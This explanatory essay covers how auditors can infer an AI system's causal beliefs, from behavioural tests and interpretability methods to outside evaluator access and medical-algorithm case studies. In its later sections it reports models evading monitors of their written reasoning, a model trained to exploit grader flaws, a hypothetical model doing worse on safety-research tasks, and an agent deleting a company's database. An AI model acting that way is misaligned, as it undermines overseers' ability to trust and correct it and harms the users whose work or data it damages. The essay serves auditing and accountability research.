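A car that learns to drive by copying a human can go wrong in a way that ordinary testing misses. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn from the same recordings, in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One model receives a view of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same view with the dashboard masked. The first learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has braked. The second has to rely on what is in the road, such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

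The effect in the car example also appears in experiments. De Haan and colleagues gave learners in several simulated control tasks and Atari games the expert's previous action as an extra input. In Pong, the learner with this input predicted the expert's unseen moves better but played worse. They also reproduce another team's results from a realistic driving simulator, comparing models with and without the car's past positions. The model with the past positions made better predictions on held-out recordings (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove only about half as far and needed a human to intervene about twice as often.

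Anyone choosing by a developer's reported score on held-out data from the same source would have picked the worse driver in both experiments. De Haan and colleagues propose intervening instead. They train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, which in effect gives them one policy for each guess about which inputs caused the expert's actions. Then they either ask the expert what to do in the situations where these policies disagree most, or let the policies act and compare their rewards. An auditor can likewise look for cases where two candidate beliefs lead to different actions, because a test can't distinguish the beliefs if both lead to the same action.

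Larger models and more data have not removed the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning, and cites recent robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Guo and colleagues study a small module that corrects a large, fixed robot model by learning from the moments when a human operator takes over. The natural design gives the module the large model's proposed action as an input. They prove that this turns the module's task into learning the operator's entire action from scratch, however much data it has. With that input removed, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate on a real socket-insertion task from 10.0% to 53.3%. This is a looser kind of causal confusion than the brake light example, because the module is left with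 an unnecessarily hard problem more than with a false cause.

Guo and colleagues also cite a dissenting paper, which attributes such failures to *covariate shift*. On that view, the copying car's small errors carry it into situations that the human never recorded, where it has not learned what to do. The two diagnoses call for different repairs. For the car, an auditor could largely tell them apart by switching the dashboard light on and off while the scene stays the same. If the braking follows the light, the car has learned the wrong cause, though it may have other faults too.

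### How much a test in shifted conditions can reveal

Switching the light is a small example of a test in shifted conditions, in which the auditor breaks a correlation that the system may depend on. A hospital could assign beds at random, so that the ward no longer indicates severity. If the system still performs well, it probably did not need that correlation. If it performs much worse, the result is harder to interpret, because unfamiliar conditions can disrupt a system for many reasons.

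Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer about behaviour in new conditions from behaviour in the old ones. They make generous assumptions. The system knows exactly how well each treatment works under the old conditions, it always picks the best option according to its own causal model, and the observer knows its goal. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models the system might hold, and their equations yield these success rates:

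| | Old conditions, either model | Blood pressure fixed, first model | Blood pressure fixed, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Under the old conditions, the two models make the same predictions about everything an observer could record, including how often each outcome occurs at each level of blood pressure. But for patients on the second drug, a system using the first model would choose B, and one using the second model would choose A. A regulator therefore could not predict the system's choice from any number of old logs.

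If the observer also has evidence that the system has learned the effects of its actions in other environments, fewer causal models remain possible, and the observer can sometimes rule out an action. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, the observer can rule out nothing, whatever the logs contain.

Two of their results bear directly on blame. The first concerns a common definition of fairness, under which a system expects its decision to turn out equally well for a person had that person belonged to another group. Any behaviour is consistent with a system that believes its decisions are fair in this sense, so observation can never show that it "intended" to be unfair, or that it came close to being fair. The second concerns beliefs about harm, about which observation can reveal a little more. If we know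 only that the success rates are 40% for A and 60% for B, the share of patients whom the system expects to recover on A but not on B could be anything from 0 to 40%. A court that asks whether the system "knew" its choice would hurt people can therefore get a range at best. Anyone with the records can still count the unequal outcomes themselves.

### Recovering a causal model from choices

If each shifted test rules out some causal models, enough tests might leave only one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that this holds under certain conditions. They measure competence by *regret*, the expected value an agent loses by not making the best available decision. Their agent learns which intervention is in force before it chooses. The interventions include fixing, flipping or shifting a variable, hiding some of the agent's inputs, and random mixtures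 of these.

If the agent has zero regret under all the distribution shifts, its choices determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the outcome. The exceptions are environments with finely balanced parameters, which have probability zero if the parameters are drawn at random. If regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate causal model, whose error grows linearly with the regret. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can use it to keep its regret low.

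The method depends on finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Return to X and Y, and suppose the system must decide whether to act. Acting is worth 1 if Y turns out to be 1 and nothing otherwise. Declining is worth 0.4 for certain. The auditor announces that X will be 1, and that with some probability the auditor will also force Y to 0. Let q be the probability that nobody touches Y, and let p be the system's own estimate of P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). Acting is then worth q × p, so the system should switch from declining to acting at

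q = 0.4 / p

The auditor raises q step by step, notes where the system's answer changes, and solves for p. If the system takes X to cause Y, p is 0.8 and the answer changes at q = 0.5. If it takes Y to cause X, p is 0.5 and the answer changes at q = 0.8.

An imperfect system may switch early or late. Suppose it sometimes picks the worse option when the loss, or regret, is no more than 0.04. The system with p = 0.8 could then switch anywhere from q = 0.45 to 0.55, and the auditor would estimate p at between 0.73 and 0.89. With a regret of 0.02, the range shrinks to between 0.76 and 0.84, so halving the regret roughly halves the error. Even the wider range is far from 0.5, so an auditor can often get the direction of an arrow right even when the system chooses fairly poorly.

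To recover a complete model, Richens and Everitt fix every variable except one and use switch points to learn how that one behaves. They then change the fixed variables in turn, and any that affects how the remaining one behaves is a direct cause of it. They begin with the variables that affect the outcome directly and work backwards. If the agent has some regret, the method can miss weak causes, but it does not add false ones.

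The researchers tested a simple version of the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no decision. When they allowed a regret of up to 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions, the method still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments. Guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers simulated the agents by calculating the best choice for each environment and adding permissible errors at random, so the experiment tests the method's arithmetic but gives little evidence of how a trained system would respond.

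### Where the theorem stops

The 2024 theorem covers single decisions that do not alter the environment on which their value depends. This includes diagnosis, because naming a disease does not change it, but excludes a course of treatment or the actions of an agent that deletes things. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even under Mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses decisions whose effects pass through the environment.

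The number of interventions is a bigger obstacle in practice. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are about 10.5 million ways to fix all but one of them, and for each, an auditor must ask a series of questions to find a switch point. Knowing in advance which variables are unconnected would reduce this a good deal. But every real auditor sees only a single action per question, not the agent's exact probabilities, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how many questions an auditor needs in that case.

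The method also assumes that the auditor knows the system's goal. Suppose the auditor thinks the system values a successful action at 1, but it actually values it at 1.6. A system that takes Y to cause X would then switch at 0.4 / (1.6 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the system takes X to cause Y. Levine points out that, without further assumptions, no amount of behaviour can determine both the goal and the causal model.

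The theorem applies to systems that choose well under every intervention, but an inquiry into harm usually begins because a system chose badly. A system with a false belief about the drug may have high regret as soon as the auditor changes who receives it, and the theorem's guarantee then no longer holds. The switch points remain informative if the auditor assumes that the system chooses consistently according to *some* causal model, true or false. The auditor can partly test that assumption. For example, a system that switches at q = 0.5 when declining is worth 0.4 should switch at q = 0.375 when declining is worth 0.3. If its answers are not consistent in this way, it may have no stable causal belief about X and Y to find.

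### Agents with goals that take many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a companion result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. The auditor varies the goal instead of the environment. Suppose a robot's grip holds 80% of the time. The auditor asks it to grip an object 50 times and lets it succeed in either of two ways: at most k grips hold, or more than k hold. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. As the auditor raises k, a competent robot will switch from the second option to the first at about 40, so the auditor can estimate the grip's success rate as 40 out of 50, or 80%.

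For a true probability P, goals with up to n steps, and an agent that succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.04, the error bound is about 0.08 for goals of 50 steps and 0.04 for goals of 200. So an agent that can manage long tasks must have learned an accurate model of what its actions lead to, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues tested the method on a trained agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound on the error, but the average error still fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

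*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. A developer therefore cannot argue that the method fails merely because the system's outputs vary from run to run, though the estimates are less precise.

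Investigators may learn less from these results than they hope. The method recovers the probabilities of what follows each action, but Richens and colleagues show that when X and Y change at the same moment, almost any such probabilities are compatible with either one causing the other. To learn the direction, the auditor has to intervene on the environment, as in the 2024 theorem. The method also recovers how the environment works, not how the agent thinks it works, and it assumes that the agent is competent in that environment. To recover the agent's own view, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent acts consistently on its own model, which is the same trade as before. An auditor who varies only the agent's goals learns nothing from an agent that optimizes only for the next step.

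A developer's claim that a system "has a world model" tells an auditor little until the developer can name an intervention whose result the system predicts correctly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict the results of actions.

### What an outside audit can certify

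As a workable rule, an outside auditor can certify how the system responded to their interventions and which causal beliefs, from a list written beforehand, those responses rule out. The auditor should report the finding with the goal they assumed the system had and the range of cases they tested.

The system that withholds the drug on ward 4 either takes the ward to be dangerous or takes it to be a sign of severe illness. The auditor needs a case in which these two beliefs lead to different decisions. If the hospital assigns beds by lottery and the system has this information, the ward no longer indicates severity, and a system that used it only as a sign should stop treating ward 4 differently. Suppose the system still withholds the drug there in 93 of 100 otherwise ordinary cases. The auditor can then report that the system did not treat the ward merely as a sign of severity, provided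 that it was trying to keep patients alive and that it took the lottery into account. The auditor could check the second condition by asking the system a few questions about the lottery.

If the system cannot be told about the lottery, the auditor can certify only that the ward changes the system's output. In either case, the report should not state what the system would do if the hospital closed ward 4, unless somebody has tried it.

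## Looking inside the system for its causal model

If the hospital's scoring system has no input for a bed lottery, an outside auditor cannot run the test that would distinguish the two beliefs about ward 4. An auditor with access to the network's internals can instead change a number that the network computes while reaching its decision. This method also avoids relying on what a system writes about itself, which newer models may be able to use to mislead their overseers. OpenAI found that its Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly when testers had told them to try, and believes this shows a need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading that reasoning.

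A neural network turns inputs into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a number, called its *activation*, from the numbers in the previous layer. Anyone who has the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, can record the activations for any inputs, overwrite some of them and let the rest of the computation continue.

### A network with two units

Suppose the hospital's network has two inputs, whether the patient is on ward 4 and whether a blood test is abnormal, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has two intermediate units:

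A = ward 4 + abnormal test

B = ward 4

The network withholds the drug whenever A is at least 1.

| Patient | A | B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other ward, normal test | 0 | 0 | Give |
| Other ward, abnormal test | 1 | 0 | Withhold |
| Ward 4, normal test | 1 | 1 | Withhold |
| Ward 4, abnormal test | 2 | 1 | Withhold |

Two causal models would explain these decisions. In the *sign model*, Ward 4 and the test are both evidence of severe illness, and the system withholds the drug from patients it estimates to be severely ill. In the *danger model*, only the test is evidence of severe illness, but Ward 4 is itself dangerous. Under this model, the system withholds the drug from patients who are in Ward 4 or whom it estimates to be severely ill.

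### Probing: can a variable be read from the activations?

A *probe* is a small separate predictor that an auditor trains to read a variable from the activations. The auditor records A and B for a few hundred past patients, fits a simple rule for guessing each patient's ward, and tests it on patients not used to fit it. Here the rule "ward 4 if B is above one half" is right every time. A probe can also read the blood test result by computing A minus B.

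A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses it. In this network, B has no effect on the decision. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about real networks. If several descriptions of a situation can be read from the activations, a probe cannot show which one the network uses. The result also depends on how the auditor describes the variable. The paper cites work on a network trained on the board game Othello, in which probes for the ordinary board gave different results from probes for a board inverted according to whose turn it was.

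A failed probe is not conclusive either, since the network may store the variable in a form that a simple predictor can't decode. A more powerful predictor might decode it, but it might instead compute the variable from whatever information about the inputs the activations preserve.

### Activation patching: does changing it change the output?

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one case with its value from another. For example, two patients have normal test results, but the one on ward 4 does not get the drug and the one on another ward does. The auditor runs the network on both cases, then reruns the ward 4 case with one activation replaced by its value from the other case.

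If the auditor replaces B's value, it falls from 1 to 0, but A is still 1 and the network still withholds the drug. If the auditor replaces A's value instead, it falls from 1 to 0 and the network gives the drug. So the ward influences the decision through A and not through B, even though the probe read the ward perfectly from B.

Because the auditor sets the value from outside, no confounder can explain the change in the output. But the second patch left the network with A at 0 and B at 1, a combination that no patient produces, since everyone on ward 4 has an A of at least 1. This is harmless here, but in a large network an unnatural combination might activate a pathway that plays no part in ordinary decisions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute among researchers over whether some published explanations rest on such dormant pathways.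 An auditor can reduce the risk of activating one by patching in values from similar patients and checking that the combination occurs in real cases.

### Two meanings of "cause"

The patch shows that A causes the network's output. Like a change to an input, it doesn't show what the system treats as a cause of death in the hospital. A could be an estimate of how ill the patient is, in which case the system treats ward 4 as a sign of illness, or a tally of separate dangers, in which case the system treats ward 4 as one of them. Replacing A changes the decision in the same way in both cases.

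An expert's report can easily move from a claim about the network to a claim about the network's model of the hospital. An auditor can check in minutes whether the unit that encodes ward 4 caused the refusal, but saying that the system believed ward 4 was dangerous requires evidence of what the unit stands for.

### Causal abstraction: does the network behave like a stated causal model?

*Causal abstraction* is an attempt to supply that evidence. The auditor writes down a causal model with its intermediate variables, and an *alignment map* that states which activations correspond to which variable. The auditor then makes the same substitution in the network and in the causal model, and compares the outputs. The share of substitutions for which the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

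In the sign model, A can stand for the estimated severity, where 1 or more means severe. The four kinds of patient make 16 recipient-donor pairs. When the auditor gives the recipient the donor's A, the network withholds the drug if the donor was on ward 4 or had an abnormal test. The sign model predicts this for all 16 pairs.

If A again stands for severity, the danger model agrees with the network on only 12 of the 16 cases. For example, when a ward 4 patient's A is replaced with that of someone with neither warning sign, the danger model predicts a refusal because the patient is still on a dangerous ward, but the network gives the drug.

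This apparently clear result in favour of the sign model depends on the decision to look for severity in A. In the danger model only the blood test indicates severity, and the blood test is A minus B. The auditor can therefore use A minus B to represent severity, and B to represent the danger of the ward. To change only the severity, the auditor keeps the recipient's B and sets A to that B plus the donor's value of A minus B. The network then withholds the drug if the recipient is on ward 4 or the donor had an abnormal test, as the danger model predicts, so the danger model scores 16 out of 16.

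Both causal models therefore fit perfectly, and nothing is left to examine, because the example already includes every weight and every possible patient. This network probably has no definite belief about why ward 4 matters, but a larger system might. If the larger system also estimated the result of a patient's blood test on admission, before any ward could have affected it, the auditor could check whether the same quantity drove that estimate. If it did, the quantity would be working as an estimate of illness, not as a tally of dangers.

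### How many explanations can fit one network

Méloux and colleagues looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then applied the two usual strategies for explaining a network.

One strategy finds a *circuit*, a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then interprets its units. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. The other starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for it in the network's activations, as in the ward example. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect alignments, with some for each. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another.

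The problem was worse in slightly larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, and one of their results gives some reason to hope that large systems have fewer valid explanations. When they trained a network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

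How much it matters which of the surviving explanations is right depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to stop the refusals on ward 4 can use any explanation that correctly predicts which change will stop them. An inquiry has a harder time, because the sign model and the danger model imply different mistakes, and perhaps different people who should have noticed them. It can still rely on conclusions that follow from every surviving explanation, such as that being on ward 4 is enough for a refusal even when the blood test is normal.

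### When the alignment map does the work

The alignment map for the danger model needed only a subtraction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map may be any reversible function, however complicated, any network fits any algorithm that gives the same outputs, under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that different inputs still have different activations, so no information is lost, and that the later layers can still produce every possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself, making it look as if the network does so.

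Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They used language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the task of working out who receives something. In "After Ann and Raj sat down, Ann passed the salt to", the next word should be "Raj". With a flexible map, an algorithm for this task matched the untrained models with 100% accuracy.

The proof no longer applies if the map must be linear, meaning that it can only rescale, add and subtract activations. Most published work imposes this limit. However, Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss, and they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Requiring a linear map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either, since both maps in the ward example are linear.

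Sutter and colleagues also found that, as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit, so training does seem to put something in the network that makes the algorithm easier to find. An inquiry should therefore insist on a control in which the auditor repeats the whole procedure, with the same kind of map, on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores as well as the real system, the score is not evidence of anything the system learned.

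### When there may be no single model to find

Causal abstraction needs a candidate model, and auditors tend to write down simple ones. Vafa and colleagues tested a network that predicts planets' positions accurately, apparently without a simple model. They simulated solar systems using Newton's laws and trained the network, which has 109 million parameters, on 10 million sequences of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

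They then trained the network a little further, to output the gravitational force on each planet. A network that already tracked masses and distances should have needed few examples to do this, but the forces it predicted were inaccurate. Next they took the network's forces in five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each sample. It returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three left out distance. The same program recovered the correct law in every sample when it worked from a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

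The Othello networks in the same study were similar. They nearly always proposed legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one of them to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same moves as the right one. It had kept little information about the position beyond what it needed to choose a legal move.

The further training limits what these results prove, because it alters the network and, if brief, may fail to draw on something the original network used. The results are also compatible with the theorem that agents able to adapt to enough changes must have a causal model, since the orbit network only had to predict positions. Still, they are a reason for an auditor to test a supposed belief separately in different groups of patients. A system could treat ward 4 as a sign of severity in elderly patients and follow an unrelated pattern in younger ones, so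 the auditor needs a finding that holds for patients like the one who died.

### What an audit can find

The best-known evidence for deep access comes from a blind exercise at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would score highly, including exploiting their flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not.

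The teams that succeeded questioned the model, searched its training data, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which split the activations into a large number of features that people can try to label. Because these teams had both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show how much looking inside the network contributed. The exercise does show that investigators with a great deal of access can find something they haven't been told about in a model built to contain it. In a real inquiry, there is no planted answer to check the investigators' findings against.

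An audit may also establish a behaviour without finding its exact cause. Suppose a developer gives a model two matched sets of coding tasks, one presented as safety research and the other as capabilities research. The model completes 40% of the first set and 60% of the second, and it does worst on the tasks where its written reasoning includes ethical doubts.

These two findings would differ in strength. Because the tasks are matched, the stated purpose very probably causes the difference in performance, whereas the doubts are only associated with that difference. The doubts may make the model work less well, or the safety framing may produce the doubts and the poor work separately, in which case removing the doubts would not improve the work. An auditor could in principle use patching to test this. The auditor would find the activations that carry the doubts, replace them with values from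 tasks that raised none, leave the stated purpose unchanged and see whether the performance gap closed. It would still be uncertain what those activations represent, but if the gap stayed open, that would be strong evidence against the doubts being the cause.

### Who gets to look inside

An investigator needs a model's weights to use any of these methods, and the leading developers keep theirs secret. In the autumn of 2026, two of them began to give selected outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026),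 the company cannot veto what the six METR staff publish. It can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how far AI is speeding up the company's research, not the inner workings of a model, but it shows how these terms work in practice, especially the right to redact. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

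OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors.

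Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. For six weeks, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, read their raw written reasoning and review OpenAI's own alignment tests. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what it received. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

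Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

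Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the pilot's scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization. If Apollo is right, the limits could prevent it from reaching any definite finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

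Of the four assessors, Goodfire has the task closest to the methods described here, because OpenAI has asked it to analyse model internals. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it does little to make OpenAI accountable to anyone outside the company.

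All these arrangements are voluntary and are meant to assess the risks of frontier models. They give no access to the family of a patient who died or to the hospital's incident team. Access may be easier to get for a small scoring system that the hospital runs on its own computers, and the network may be simple enough to examine thoroughly.

### What an internal finding would need

Before a court or regulator relies on a finding about a system's internals, it should know whether the auditor stated the claim in advance. Alignment maps are so flexible that someone who searches long enough will probably find a match. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach for safety assessments, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer and report the results publicly. For ward 4, the auditor would write down both causal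 models, the kind of map allowed and the result that would count against each model before testing them. The auditor would then report every model that passed, not just the preferred one.

The finding also has to concern the system that made the decision. The auditor first has to reproduce the refusal, using the same version of the weights and the inputs from that day, before changing anything. The auditor should then show that changing the relevant activation reverses the decision in the patient's case, since an effect that appears on average may be absent in a single case.

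An internal finding is much more convincing if it predicts something nobody has yet observed. If the auditor concludes that the system treats ward 4 as a sign of severity, that conclusion should imply particular decisions about patients the system has not seen, which somebody else can check without looking inside the system. A finding with no consequences for behaviour would be of little use to the forum even if it were true.

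The forum also needs to know how often the method is wrong. Researchers could measure this with a test designed like Anthropic's exercise. They would train 20 systems on artificial hospital records, ten on records in which the ward is only a sign of illness and ten on records in which it is really dangerous. They would confirm from each system's behaviour which belief it had learned, and then give the auditor the networks without the answers. An auditor who identified 19 correctly would have shown that the method works on systems of this kind. One who identified 11 would have done about as well as by tossing a coin, and the forum should give that auditor's opinion of the real system very little weight.

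Finally, the other side's expert must be able to repeat the work. The expert could examine the weights on the developer's premises under a duty of confidentiality, much as the embedded assessors do, so the developer would not need to publish them. But if the developer chooses the expert, defines the scope and redacts the evidence, the party whose conduct is in question controls most of what the forum can learn.

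## Telling a false causal belief from a wrong goal

Investigators may know what a system treated as a cause and still not know why it did harm. A system's action depends on what it expects each choice to cause and how much weight it gives each result. Suppose a system sends a pneumonia patient home and she dies. It may have wrongly inferred that a hospital bed would do little for her, or it may have estimated the benefit correctly but been designed to give too much weight to keeping beds free. The record of the decision could look the same either way. But investigators would trace a false belief to whoever chose the training records and checked what the system learned from them, and a wrong goal to whoever decided what the system should aim for. The same question arises for the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, which may have misjudged what the deletion would affect or may have put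 clearing an error ahead of keeping the data.

### Correcting the belief, the goal, or both

An investigator can often tell a false causal belief from a wrong goal by correcting one and rerunning the decision. A goal counts as right if the forum would accept it as what the system should have pursued, so this part of the test always involves a value judgement.

| | Goal right | Goal wrong |
|---|---|---|
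| Belief true | No correction changes the action. The harm was bad luck or came from elsewhere, such as a mistyped input. | Correcting the goal changes the action. There is no false belief to correct. |
| Belief false | Correcting the belief changes the action. The goal needs no correction. | Correcting either one may be enough, or only correcting both. |

The bottom right cell can mislead an investigator who makes only one correction at a time. Suppose admission would cut the patient's risk of dying by 10 percentage points, and the hospital wants to admit anyone who would gain more than 2 points. The system estimates her gain at 1 point, and its designers set the threshold at 15. If the investigator corrects only the belief, the system still sends her home, because 10 is less than 15. If the investigator corrects only the goal, the system still sends her home, because 1 is less than 2. Each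 fault would seem harmless, although correcting both would have led the system to admit her.

If the errors are smaller, with the system estimating her gain at 5 points and the threshold set at 8, either correction alone gets her admitted, and an investigator who stops after one successful test will miss the other fault. The investigator should therefore rerun the decision three times, once with the belief corrected, once with the goal corrected, and once with both corrected.

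The test also requires that somebody know the true effect of a bed and that the system's belief and goal can be changed separately. Three well-known medical systems meet these requirements to very different degrees.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015), one of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

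The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients. A later account from the project, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble sooner and so reach a doctor earlier.

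The rule was sound as a forecast of who would die under the usual care. It would have become a false causal belief if a hospital had used it to decide who got that care. The forecast estimates P(death | asthma), but the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)). These differ because sending asthmatics home removes the treatment that kept their death rate low.

This case belongs in the cell for a false belief and a right goal. The team wanted to reduce admissions without worsening outcomes, a goal few people would object to, and correcting the belief was enough. The team could do that by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive in its logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted risk factors.

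The asthma rule harmed nobody, because the team noticed it before any trial. The team left the project's neural networks out of the planned trial, although they were its most accurate models. It assumed they had learned the asthma pattern too and knew several ways to repair that, but it worried more about similar patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home.

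Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data on 14,199 patients, using a type of model that produces a separate graph for each risk factor. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, and it showed the asthma pattern again. It also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and they suspect the same explanation. An expert can delete or redraw these graphs.

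But correcting the belief is hard. Deleting the graph makes the model treat asthma as irrelevant, which is also false. Redrawing it requires a figure that the records can't easily supply if hospitals sent few asthmatics home. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs show correlations, which would change if somebody added or removed a factor and retrained the model. An investigator who removed asthma and retrained the model might therefore find the same pattern under wheezing, another of the 46 recorded factors.

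### The care-management algorithm

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments, and use commercial algorithms to find these patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider those above the 55th.

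The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Even an accurate cost forecast was a biased measure of illness, because Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination all reduce the care that Black patients receive.

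The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also ran something very close to the goal test by training new models on the same records in the same way, changing only what the models predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost and 26.7% Black when the target was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. This comparison is a better guide than the simulation to what a different target would achieve in practice, because the simulation assumes that Black and White patients at the cut-off are equally healthy.

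The system's beliefs about cost were accurate, so correcting them would have achieved nothing. Its goal was wrong because the designers falsely assumed that cost could stand in for need, and a forum can question them about that assumption. They would have a partial defence, because the programme was meant to save money as well as help patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that cost was the standard target across the industry.

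Changing the target would have left a second assumption untested. Health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme. This is a causal claim, and even perfect predictions of illness would not show whether it is true.

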